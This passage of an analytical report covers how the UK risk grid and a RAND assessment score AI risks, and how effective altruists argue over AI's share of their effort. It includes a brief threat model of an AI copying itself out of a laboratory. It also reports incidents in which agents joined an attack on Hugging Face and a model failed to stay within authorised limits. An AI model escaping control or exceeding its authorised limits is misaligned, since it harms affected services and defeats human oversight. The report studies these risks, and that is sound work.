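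AI affects the grid indirectly, because the officials responsible for an acute risk have to show at every update how chronic risks make it worse. The guide's example is that AI can automate cyber attacks, which makes them faster and lets less skilled people carry them out. More capable AI could therefore push several cyber risks up the grid, but a reader couldn't tell how much of the rise was due to AI.

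The government's reason for not scoring AI makes sense for job losses, which have no starting date and no single worst case, but it is less convincing for loss of control. An AI system copying itself out of a laboratory would be a distinct event, and officials would have to respond within hours. The government already splits climate change this way, treating warming as chronic and scoring heatwaves and floods as acute. Lack of precedent isn't enough reason to leave out loss of control either, since the grid includes nuclear miscalculation between other countries.

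### What score AI might get

Ord's estimate of a 10 per cent risk of an AI catastrophe over a century, spread evenly, is about 0.5 per cent every five years, which scores 2 for likelihood on the British scale. Greaves and MacAskill's estimate of 0.1 per cent is 0.005 per cent every five years, which scores 1. Either catastrophe would score 5 for impact.

Other experts would rate AI much higher. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. For 18 of the 24 kinds of AI risk they considered, the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 10 per cent or more if developers and governments carry on as usual. Each of these risks would score at least 4 for likelihood and probably 5 for impact, like a pandemic.

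The study's examples of catastrophic harm were more than a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion. If each life is valued at $10 million, a million deaths are equivalent to a loss of $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold. An expert could therefore put the chance of catastrophic harm at 10 per cent because of the risk of a very expensive cyber attack, without expecting mass deaths.

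A similar problem affects an Australian study that used the British method. *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025), the researchers' article in The Strategist, reports that 64 experts in AI and governance assessed five threats to Australia. They estimated a 10 to 20 per cent chance that a laboratory will lose control of a model within five years, causing at least moderate harm. The researchers conclude that loss of control is comparable to a pandemic in likelihood and consequences.

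"Moderate" harm in that study starts at ten deaths or a cost of $20 million, whereas Britain's pandemic estimate is the chance of a scenario with up to 840,000 deaths. The 10 to 20 per cent for loss of control therefore includes mild cases, and the chance of the worst plausible case must be lower. The experts scored severity separately, and may well have thought that loss of control would be terrible. Their top priority was AI giving more people access to dangerous capabilities, such as building biological weapons, which they thought 40 to 50 per cent likely to cause at least moderate harm.

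Someone scoring loss of control would also have to decide whether it is an accident or an attack, because the likelihood of attacks is assessed over two years and that of accidents over five. A danger with a 1.5 per cent chance of happening each year has a 3 per cent chance over two years, which scores 3, and a 7 per cent chance over five years, which scores 4. The same danger would therefore get a higher likelihood score as an accident than as an attack, although the government says its scores allow like-for-like comparison between malicious and other risks.

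### How the grid compresses the largest risks

80,000 Hours also used logarithmic scores, but its impact scale had no ceiling. On the British scale, any event that kills more than 1,000 people gets the maximum score for deaths. The three invented risks below differ only in how many people they kill and how likely they are.

| | Deaths if it happens | Chance in five years | Expected deaths | Impact | Likelihood |
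|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 2,000 | 10% | 200 | 5 | 4 |
| Risk B | 200,000 | 10% | 20,000 | 5 | 4 |
| Risk C | 67 million | 0.1% | 67,000 | 5 | 1 |

Risks A and B share a cell, although B is expected to kill a hundred times as many people as A. Risk C would kill everyone in the country and has the highest expected deaths of the three. But it sits three columns to the left of the others, so a planner who started with the most likely catastrophic risks would reach it last.

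The scores for real entries also compress large differences. The internal assessment includes an outbreak of a new infectious disease that Britain contains, with up to 2,000 cases and 500 deaths. Its overall impact score is 4, while a pandemic that kills 840,000 people scores 5. The likelihood bands are also wide, so a 6 per cent chance and a 24 per cent chance both score 4.

The ceiling does little harm in emergency planning. The government prepares for consequences that many disasters share, such as mass casualties or the loss of essential services, and its stockpiles and response teams can help whatever the cause. A disaster that kills 2,000 people already requires most of those supplies and teams. The ceiling matters when somebody uses the grid to decide which danger most deserves money for prevention, because the difference between 2,000 deaths and 67 million is then the most important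 fact about the two risks.

Short assessment periods can also hide risks that are further off. Suppose an official in 2026 thinks there is no chance of an AI catastrophe before 2032 and a 20 per cent chance in the ten years after that. A five-year assessment would give the risk the lowest possible score, even though 2026 might be the best time to start on research, laws and international agreements, which can take a decade. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's proposed period of 15 to 25 years would cover this danger, but the estimates would be much less certain.

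The scores also focus on harm to the United Kingdom, even for events abroad. Malaria kills very few people in Britain, so it would be unlikely to score as high as AI on this grid.

### From the grid to a budget

In the 2026 register, a pandemic and a failure of the water supply are in the same cell of the risk matrix, but that doesn't mean they should have equal budgets. The water risk had the lowest impact score in 2025 and moved to the highest after further analysis found much more serious effects on essential services. The government deserves credit for changing the score so sharply when the evidence changed.

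To set a budget, we need to know what the next pound would achieve. Suppose £100 million would cut the chance of a water failure that kills 2,000 people from 10 to 5 per cent, saving 100 lives on average. If the same sum cut the chance of a pandemic that kills 840,000 from 10 to 9.9 per cent, it would save 840 lives on average. The grid shows the scale of a risk but not its neglectedness or solvability. A cost-benefit test would also need what others already spend on the risk and what reducing it would cost, and the grid includes neither.

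Outsiders can read the scenarios and see the final scores, which they can't do for AI, but they can't see the full classified assessment. The government also groups some sensitive risks and plots the average of their scores, so a group with one minor and one catastrophic risk would appear as moderate. The department responsible for a risk scores it first, so the final score depends a lot on how firmly the outside experts challenge that first score.

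In the United States, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 required the Department of Homeland Security to assess the worst global dangers over the next 30 years. The research organisation RAND carried out the assessment and published it in 2024. The report covers AI alongside nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, asteroids and comets, and supervolcanoes.

RAND treated AI mainly as something that could make other dangers worse, including nuclear war and pandemics, though it also considered whether people might lose control over their own future. It regarded the likelihood and the consequences as highly uncertain. The American assessment is better suited to extreme risks because it covers a longer period and has no ceiling at 1,000 deaths. But it is no more useful for dividing a budget, because it doesn't rank the dangers by what a dollar would achieve.

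It is hard to find any spending that either exercise has changed. The British register attaches no sums to its scores, and the American law required an assessment and a plan but no budget. A high score doesn't guarantee good preparation either. The British government had long identified a pandemic as one of the country's most serious risks, but before 2023 it based its scenario on influenza. In the foreword to the 2025 edition, the minister responsible, Pat McFadden, wrote that Covid-19 and the Grenfell Tower fire had shown that the country "was not as prepared as it should have been".

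## The dispute over AI's share of one community's effort

Effective altruism has no central authority that decides how to divide its effort among causes. Its members work for separate organisations, give their own money, and argue on a public forum about how much of the movement should focus on AI. One post from late 2025 called for the movement to make preparing for advanced AI a central mission, while another called for it to reconsider whether such AI is coming soon.

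### The shares MacAskill proposed

William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, wrote *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025) for a meeting of the movement's organisers. He proposed that the movement take on the whole transition to a world with AGI. That includes AI safety as well as questions that few people study, such as whether a small group could use AI to seize power, what character AI systems should have, and whether they have interests of their own. Some of his colleagues thought the movement would fade now that AI safety had become its own field, while others wanted it to return to global health, animal welfare and charitable giving.

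| What he would divide | Proposed share | Reason for the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching material | 30% or more on causes outside the classic ones | The general case that these causes are large and neglected |
| Online debate | About 50% on the transition to AGI | The ideas are "fresher and juicier", and AI attracts more interest |
| People's main work | About 15% outside the classic causes, rising to 30% or more | The new fields have few organisations that could employ people |
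| People's plans | 50% or more considering such a move within a few years | The same |

The classic causes are global health, animal welfare, biosecurity and AI safety, so the 15 per cent is only part of AI's share. If 40 per cent of members already worked on AI safety, the plan could put about 55 per cent of them on AI. The memo doesn't say how the classic causes should divide the rest.

All four shares are judgements. The nearest thing to a calculation is in the comments, where the philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that a good future requires avoiding both an AI takeover and a future that people waste even though AI stays under control. The chance of a good future therefore depends on multiplying the chances of avoiding each danger. MacAskill replied with his own example.

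| | Ord's example | MacAskill's example |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of AI takeover | 90% | 90% |
| Value lost to other problems if there is no takeover | 90% | 50% |
| Expected value, as a share of the best future | 1% | 5% |
| After removing all takeover risk | 10% | 50% |
| After halving both problems | 30% | 41% |

In MacAskill's example, removing all the takeover risk does more good than halving both problems, but he thinks halving both is probably easier. That supports some work on each, but it doesn't establish the 15 per cent figure. On his figures, cutting takeover risk by one percentage point adds half a point of expected value, while cutting the other loss by one point adds a tenth of a point. For extra work on the newer causes to do as much good, cutting that loss by one point must therefore take at most a fifth as much effort as cutting takeover risk by one point. It may, since MacAskill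 says almost nobody is training people for these causes, but he doesn't estimate the effort required.

Nick Laing, a commenter who also questioned the Cross-Cause Fund, warned against moving people to the next idea too soon, because years of experience in animal welfare or health are hard to replace. Another thought newcomers could easily do harm in fields with so little mentorship and feedback. A third agreed that the new causes were neglected and would worry if more than 50 to 60 per cent of the movement's discussion were about AI.

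### A request to think again

Yarrow Bouchard, who helped run a university effective altruism group for several years, doubts that AGI is near. In October 2025 she asked on the forum whether a crash in AI investment would change anyone's view (*If an AI financial bubble popped, how much would that change*), and in December she posted *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble popping*. She argues that investors are paying for large productivity gains that AI has not delivered and probably won't, because language models have basic flaws that more computing power can't fix. She would therefore see a crash as a strong sign that the movement had been too optimistic about what AI can do.

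Bouchard cites a survey in which 76 per cent of AI experts thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. She also cites Ord's estimate that one more leap in ability through reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, would take a million times the total training compute. During 2025, the Metaculus forecast for the arrival of AGI moved from 2030 to 2033. Bouchard puts the chance of AGI within ten years at much less than 0.05 per cent, although she says such guesses, including her own, have very little value.

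Much of Bouchard's post criticises the movement's habits of reasoning. She says people treat personal guesses as data and push back the dates of failed predictions without asking what went wrong. She hopes a crash would prompt soul-searching like that which followed the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major donor. The philosopher Richard Chappell answered that a modest chance of AGI is enough to justify precautions, and that a crash wouldn't show the precautions were unreasonable, just as one election result doesn't discredit a forecaster who gave the winner a 40 per cent chance. Bouchard replied that she had never proposed ignoring unlikely disasters, and had objected because people who put the chance at 50 per cent may be wrong by several orders of magnitude.

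### Whether a 10 per cent chance is enough

In the discussion of Bouchard's post, the commenter Mjreard argued that most experts could call AGI "unlikely" and still give it at least a 10 per cent chance. He said that was more than enough to justify the movement's effort, which he put at a few hundred people and a few hundred million dollars a year. Other commenters noted that the survey doesn't show what probability the experts had in mind.

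Another user, Arepo, objected that 10 per cent can't justify a budget by itself, because the same money could reduce the risk of nuclear war. If there is a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI this decade, and a 10 per cent chance that such AI would kill everyone, the risk of extinction is 1 per cent. Arepo thinks it reasonable to put the risk of other catastrophes at 1 to 2 per cent a year, or about 10 to 18 per cent a decade, and the harm from a collapse at nearly half that of extinction. On those numbers, the expected harm from other catastrophes is five to nine times that from AI. AI could still deserve more of the next dollar, but someone would have to show that it is more neglected or easier to influence.

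Arepo added that some work done in the name of AI safety, such as urging America to race China, may increase the danger. A budget for "AI safety" can therefore include projects that work against each other.

Bouchard also argues for waiting. Once researchers know how AGI will work, she says, we might learn more about making it safe from a single $1 million grant than we would from a billionaire's whole fortune today. If she is right about the size of the gain, waiting is the better choice even with a 10 per cent chance that AGI arrives first. But she has no evidence for the gain, and later researchers may need the experience that comes from today's grants. A commenter also asked why basic science would help us prepare if today's systems are too different from AGI for us to learn anything from them.

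In reply, one commenter accepted that AGI deserves some effort but asked whether the *scale* of that effort was justified, and how the community would reach that conclusion. The commenter favoured moving resources to other issues because so many talented people now choose careers in AI, but said that the community first had to agree on a transparent method. The point about careers is weak because, as another commenter observed, most people who work in AI are trying to make it more capable and reliable. The request for a method is much harder to answer. Mjreard's 10 per cent helps decide when to spend something, but not how much, and MacAskill's shares do not come from a formula.

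### What a crash would and wouldn't show

The bubble argument combines the claims that AI shares are overpriced, that progress will stall, and that the movement overrates AI risk. Any of these can be true without the others. Competing companies might cut prices until none makes a profit while their models keep improving, much as internet use kept growing after the dot-com crash. Progress could also stall at a level that lets criminals automate cyber attacks.

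A reply to Bouchard's October question distinguished two ways in which finance matters. A crash could slow AI by leaving companies without the money to train new models. Share prices may also indicate what investors know, but they are a poor indicator because they could fall over export controls on rare earths or trouble in Taiwan. The reply also argued that anyone who would expect AGI later after a crash should expect it sooner after a boom.

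Suppose, using invented numbers, that a donor gives transformative AI a 20 per cent chance within ten years. She thinks a crash in the next few years is 40 per cent likely if such AI is coming and 60 per cent likely if it isn't. After a crash, her estimate should fall to 0.2 × 0.4 / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.6), or 14 per cent. If there is no crash, it should rise to 27 per cent.

The next table shows the ideal shares these estimates imply, assuming logarithmic returns. It also assumes that AI's weight is proportional to the probability and equals two-thirds of the combined weight of all other causes when the probability is 20 per cent.

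| Chance of transformative AI within ten years | AI's ideal share |
|---|---|
| 27% (no crash) | 48% |
| 20% (starting point) | 40% |
| 14% (after a crash) | 32% |
| 10% (Mjreard's threshold) | 25% |
| 0.05% (Bouchard's upper limit) | 0.2% |

A crash should shift this donor's budget by eight points, which matters but is far from a reversal. She would need evidence about the technology itself to adopt Bouchard's view.

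### The record by October 2026

The crash that Bouchard was waiting for had not come by early October 2026, so it had not tested anyone's views. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. But Bouchard also listed six other things that would help change her mind and gave each a weight out of five.

Bouchard gave full marks to AI systems independently producing new, correct ideas in fields such as science or philosophy. A commenter proposed a more precise test, the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. The best model then scored 18 per cent on that tier, and he expected models to master it in about five years, but it took nine months. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version.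 Bouchard had declined to treat the benchmark as evidence, because solving set problems differs from doing research. However, The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reports that in October OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many with proofs that a computer can check. OpenAI warned that the unchecked results might contain errors. If even a small part of this work is new and correct, it meets Bouchard's condition in mathematics.

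Research in other fields is less advanced. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had done the original work rejected both results.

AI progress shows little sign of a general stall. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, slightly faster than its recent average of about 14 points a year.

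Bouchard gave three marks out of five to applications profitable enough to justify the investment, meaning profit for the customers, not the AI companies. Her case is stronger here. OpenAI's annual revenue was running near $70 billion by September 2026, according to unnamed sources in Axios' *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, but the company still spends far more than it earns. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that the share of firms reporting any effect on their operating profit was flat at 37 per cent. AI shares may well be overpriced even though the models have improved much faster than she expected.

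Recent incidents are more direct evidence about the risk. METR, which tests AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Reuters reported that OpenAI then shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests. These events weaken the argument for waiting, because they show that researchers can already study systems that coordinate in ways their makers didn't intend, even without AGI. They don't show that AI could disempower humanity.

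Forecasts of AI progress have erred in both directions. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes scepticism in 2025, followed in early 2026 by a rush of experts predicting an imminent intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. It adds that AI just got a bit more useful every month. In July 2026, the Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system was October 2032, only slightly earlier than the 2033 date Bouchard had quoted.

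One commenter who had asked for outside scrutiny of the movement's claims later returned to the thread convinced that AGI could be near and that a huge investment in safety was justified. Recent advances had changed the commenter's mind, as had the argument that brute computing power usually beats cleverer methods. The commenter added that today's AI already makes cyber attacks and disinformation cheaper, so the case for better safeguards doesn't depend on AGI.

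### News that pushes both ways

Faster AI progress makes the problem more serious, but it can also reduce how much good one more recruit does. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe doubles, alarmed governments and donors triple spending on safety, and the time left before AGI falls from eight years to four. The table compares a researcher who can start today with a student who first needs three years of training, assuming each year of work does the same amount of good.

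| | Researcher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| The danger doubles | × 2 | × 2 |
| Others triple their spending | × 1/3 | × 1/3 |
| Less time to work | 8 years to 4: × 1/2 | 5 years to 1: × 1/5 |
| Value compared with before | 33% | 13% |

For the researcher's kind of work, the doubled danger and the halved time cancel, so AI's ideal share of society's money doesn't change. The next researcher is worth less only because other people have entered the field. MacAskill uses the student's problem to argue that university groups should teach other subjects besides AI safety. A 20-year-old who joined in 2025 would start contributing in 2028 at the earliest, perhaps too late for technical safety work but in time for the questions that come after it.

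A crash can also both lower and raise the value of safety spending. In the donor's example it cuts the chance of transformative AI from 20 to 14 per cent, which lowers the value of safety work by 29 per cent. If it also halves what others spend on safety, because their wealth is in AI shares, the value of the next dollar doubles. Together, the two effects make that dollar worth 43 per cent more. AI safety depends heavily on a few fortunes tied to technology companies, whereas governments pay for most health care, so a crash could leave safety work unusually short of money, although Bouchard expects funding to survive.

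### What a revision rule would contain

A revision rule is a promise about which evidence will change a budget and by how much. It needs an indicator, a threshold, a review date and a resulting change. The people in this dispute have supplied only parts of such a rule.

| Source | Indicator | Threshold | Review date | Resulting change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill, on his own work | The state of the world | None | After about five years | None stated |
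| Bouchard, on her own view | Six weighted developments | None in numbers | None | She would decide that she was wrong |
| untanglerfish's request to 80,000 Hours | Investment in AI, or a named benchmark | A stated sum, or failure on the benchmark | 2030 for the benchmark | A return to a broader focus |

Neither 80,000 Hours nor any of the funders discussed so far appears to have published a rule with all four parts.

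Bouchard thought none of her six developments had happened yet, while Mjreard thought five already had "to substantial degrees". A numerical threshold would have prevented that argument. The indicator also has to remain useful until the review. Within a year of the exchange about FrontierMath's hardest tier, that tier could no longer measure further progress. METR warns that its estimates of the length of tasks AI can complete are unreliable above 16 hours, a level one model reached in spring 2026.

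A foundation that gives AI 40 per cent of its new grants could adopt a rule like this:

- Indicator: the success rate of AI systems on research projects that take a skilled person a month, which an outside body sets and keeps secret until the test.
- Threshold: above 50 per cent or below 10 per cent.
- Review date: 1 January 2028.
- Resulting change: AI's share rises to 48 per cent above the upper threshold, falls to 32 per cent below the lower one, and otherwise stays at 40.

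The foundation would then subtract what other donors already give to each cause, as the community did in the two-line example. Without this step, news of advances in AI's abilities would always bring AI safety more money, even if governments had just greatly increased their own funding for it. The shares in the rule are still judgements, but critics could dispute them before anybody knew the result, and the foundation couldn't explain away an awkward result afterwards.

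A rule also needs somebody to enforce it. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. There may have been good reasons for the change, but a promise doesn't reassure outsiders much if its maker can withdraw it unilaterally. A foundation could at least agree to publish its reasons for any change to the rule and wait a year before the change took effect.

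Some people prefer to bet. When a commenter asked whether Bouchard would stake money on her view, she said yes in principle but doubted that anyone could enforce payment. Another commenter pointed out that a 2 per cent chance of the judge ruling wrongly matters more than the event itself to somebody who puts the chance of AGI below 1 per cent. Budget rules face the same problem, so they work better with events that are reasonably likely either way.

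### Judging the cause that pays you

An organisation that works only on AI would lose donors, staff and standing if it concluded that AI deserved less attention and money. 80,000 Hours no longer investigates problems unrelated to AI, so even if its staff are honest, they are also less likely to come across evidence for a rival cause.

Money adds to the pressure. MacAskill writes that some employers offer new safety researchers about $1 million a year, partly in company shares, and that hundreds of people with wealth tied to AI will soon have large sums to donate. A researcher paid in shares gains if the company prospers. A charity that hopes for those donations has a reason to stress the danger, but also a reason not to campaign for a halt to AI development. The direction of the overall bias is therefore hard to determine.

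Reputation can matter as much as money. Wei Dai, a former cryptography researcher, warned MacAskill that in a new movement to solve the problems of the AGI transition, people's livelihoods and status would depend on having solutions, so they might resist the conclusion that the problems need a long pause in AI development. Dai credits his own self-doubt to cryptography, where colleagues quickly found the flaws in his ideas, and few people who work on AI's long-term effects are corrected so quickly.

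Critics have interests too. A commenter associated with ALLFED, a group that plans for feeding people after a global catastrophe, said that funding for catastrophic risks other than AI had fallen too far. He reported that ALLFED had shrunk and that several similar groups had moved almost entirely to AI, and he admitted his bias. Anybody with the grant records could still check his claim about the funding.

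The best protection is to let people with nothing at stake examine the claims. Bouchard suggests that organisations with enough money should routinely pay outside experts to review their research. She says that when she reported two errors in a forecasting survey, other users dismissed her, and the researchers fixed one of the errors only after someone else stepped in. The commenter who later changed sides had also wanted an organised and funded opposition to test the movement's assumptions. Funders could go further and promise staff a year's pay if they review their own programme and recommend closing it. For a team of ten who each cost $150,000 a year, that would be $1.5 million, less than 0.1 per cent of what Manifund's thirteen funders expect to give to AI safety in 2026.
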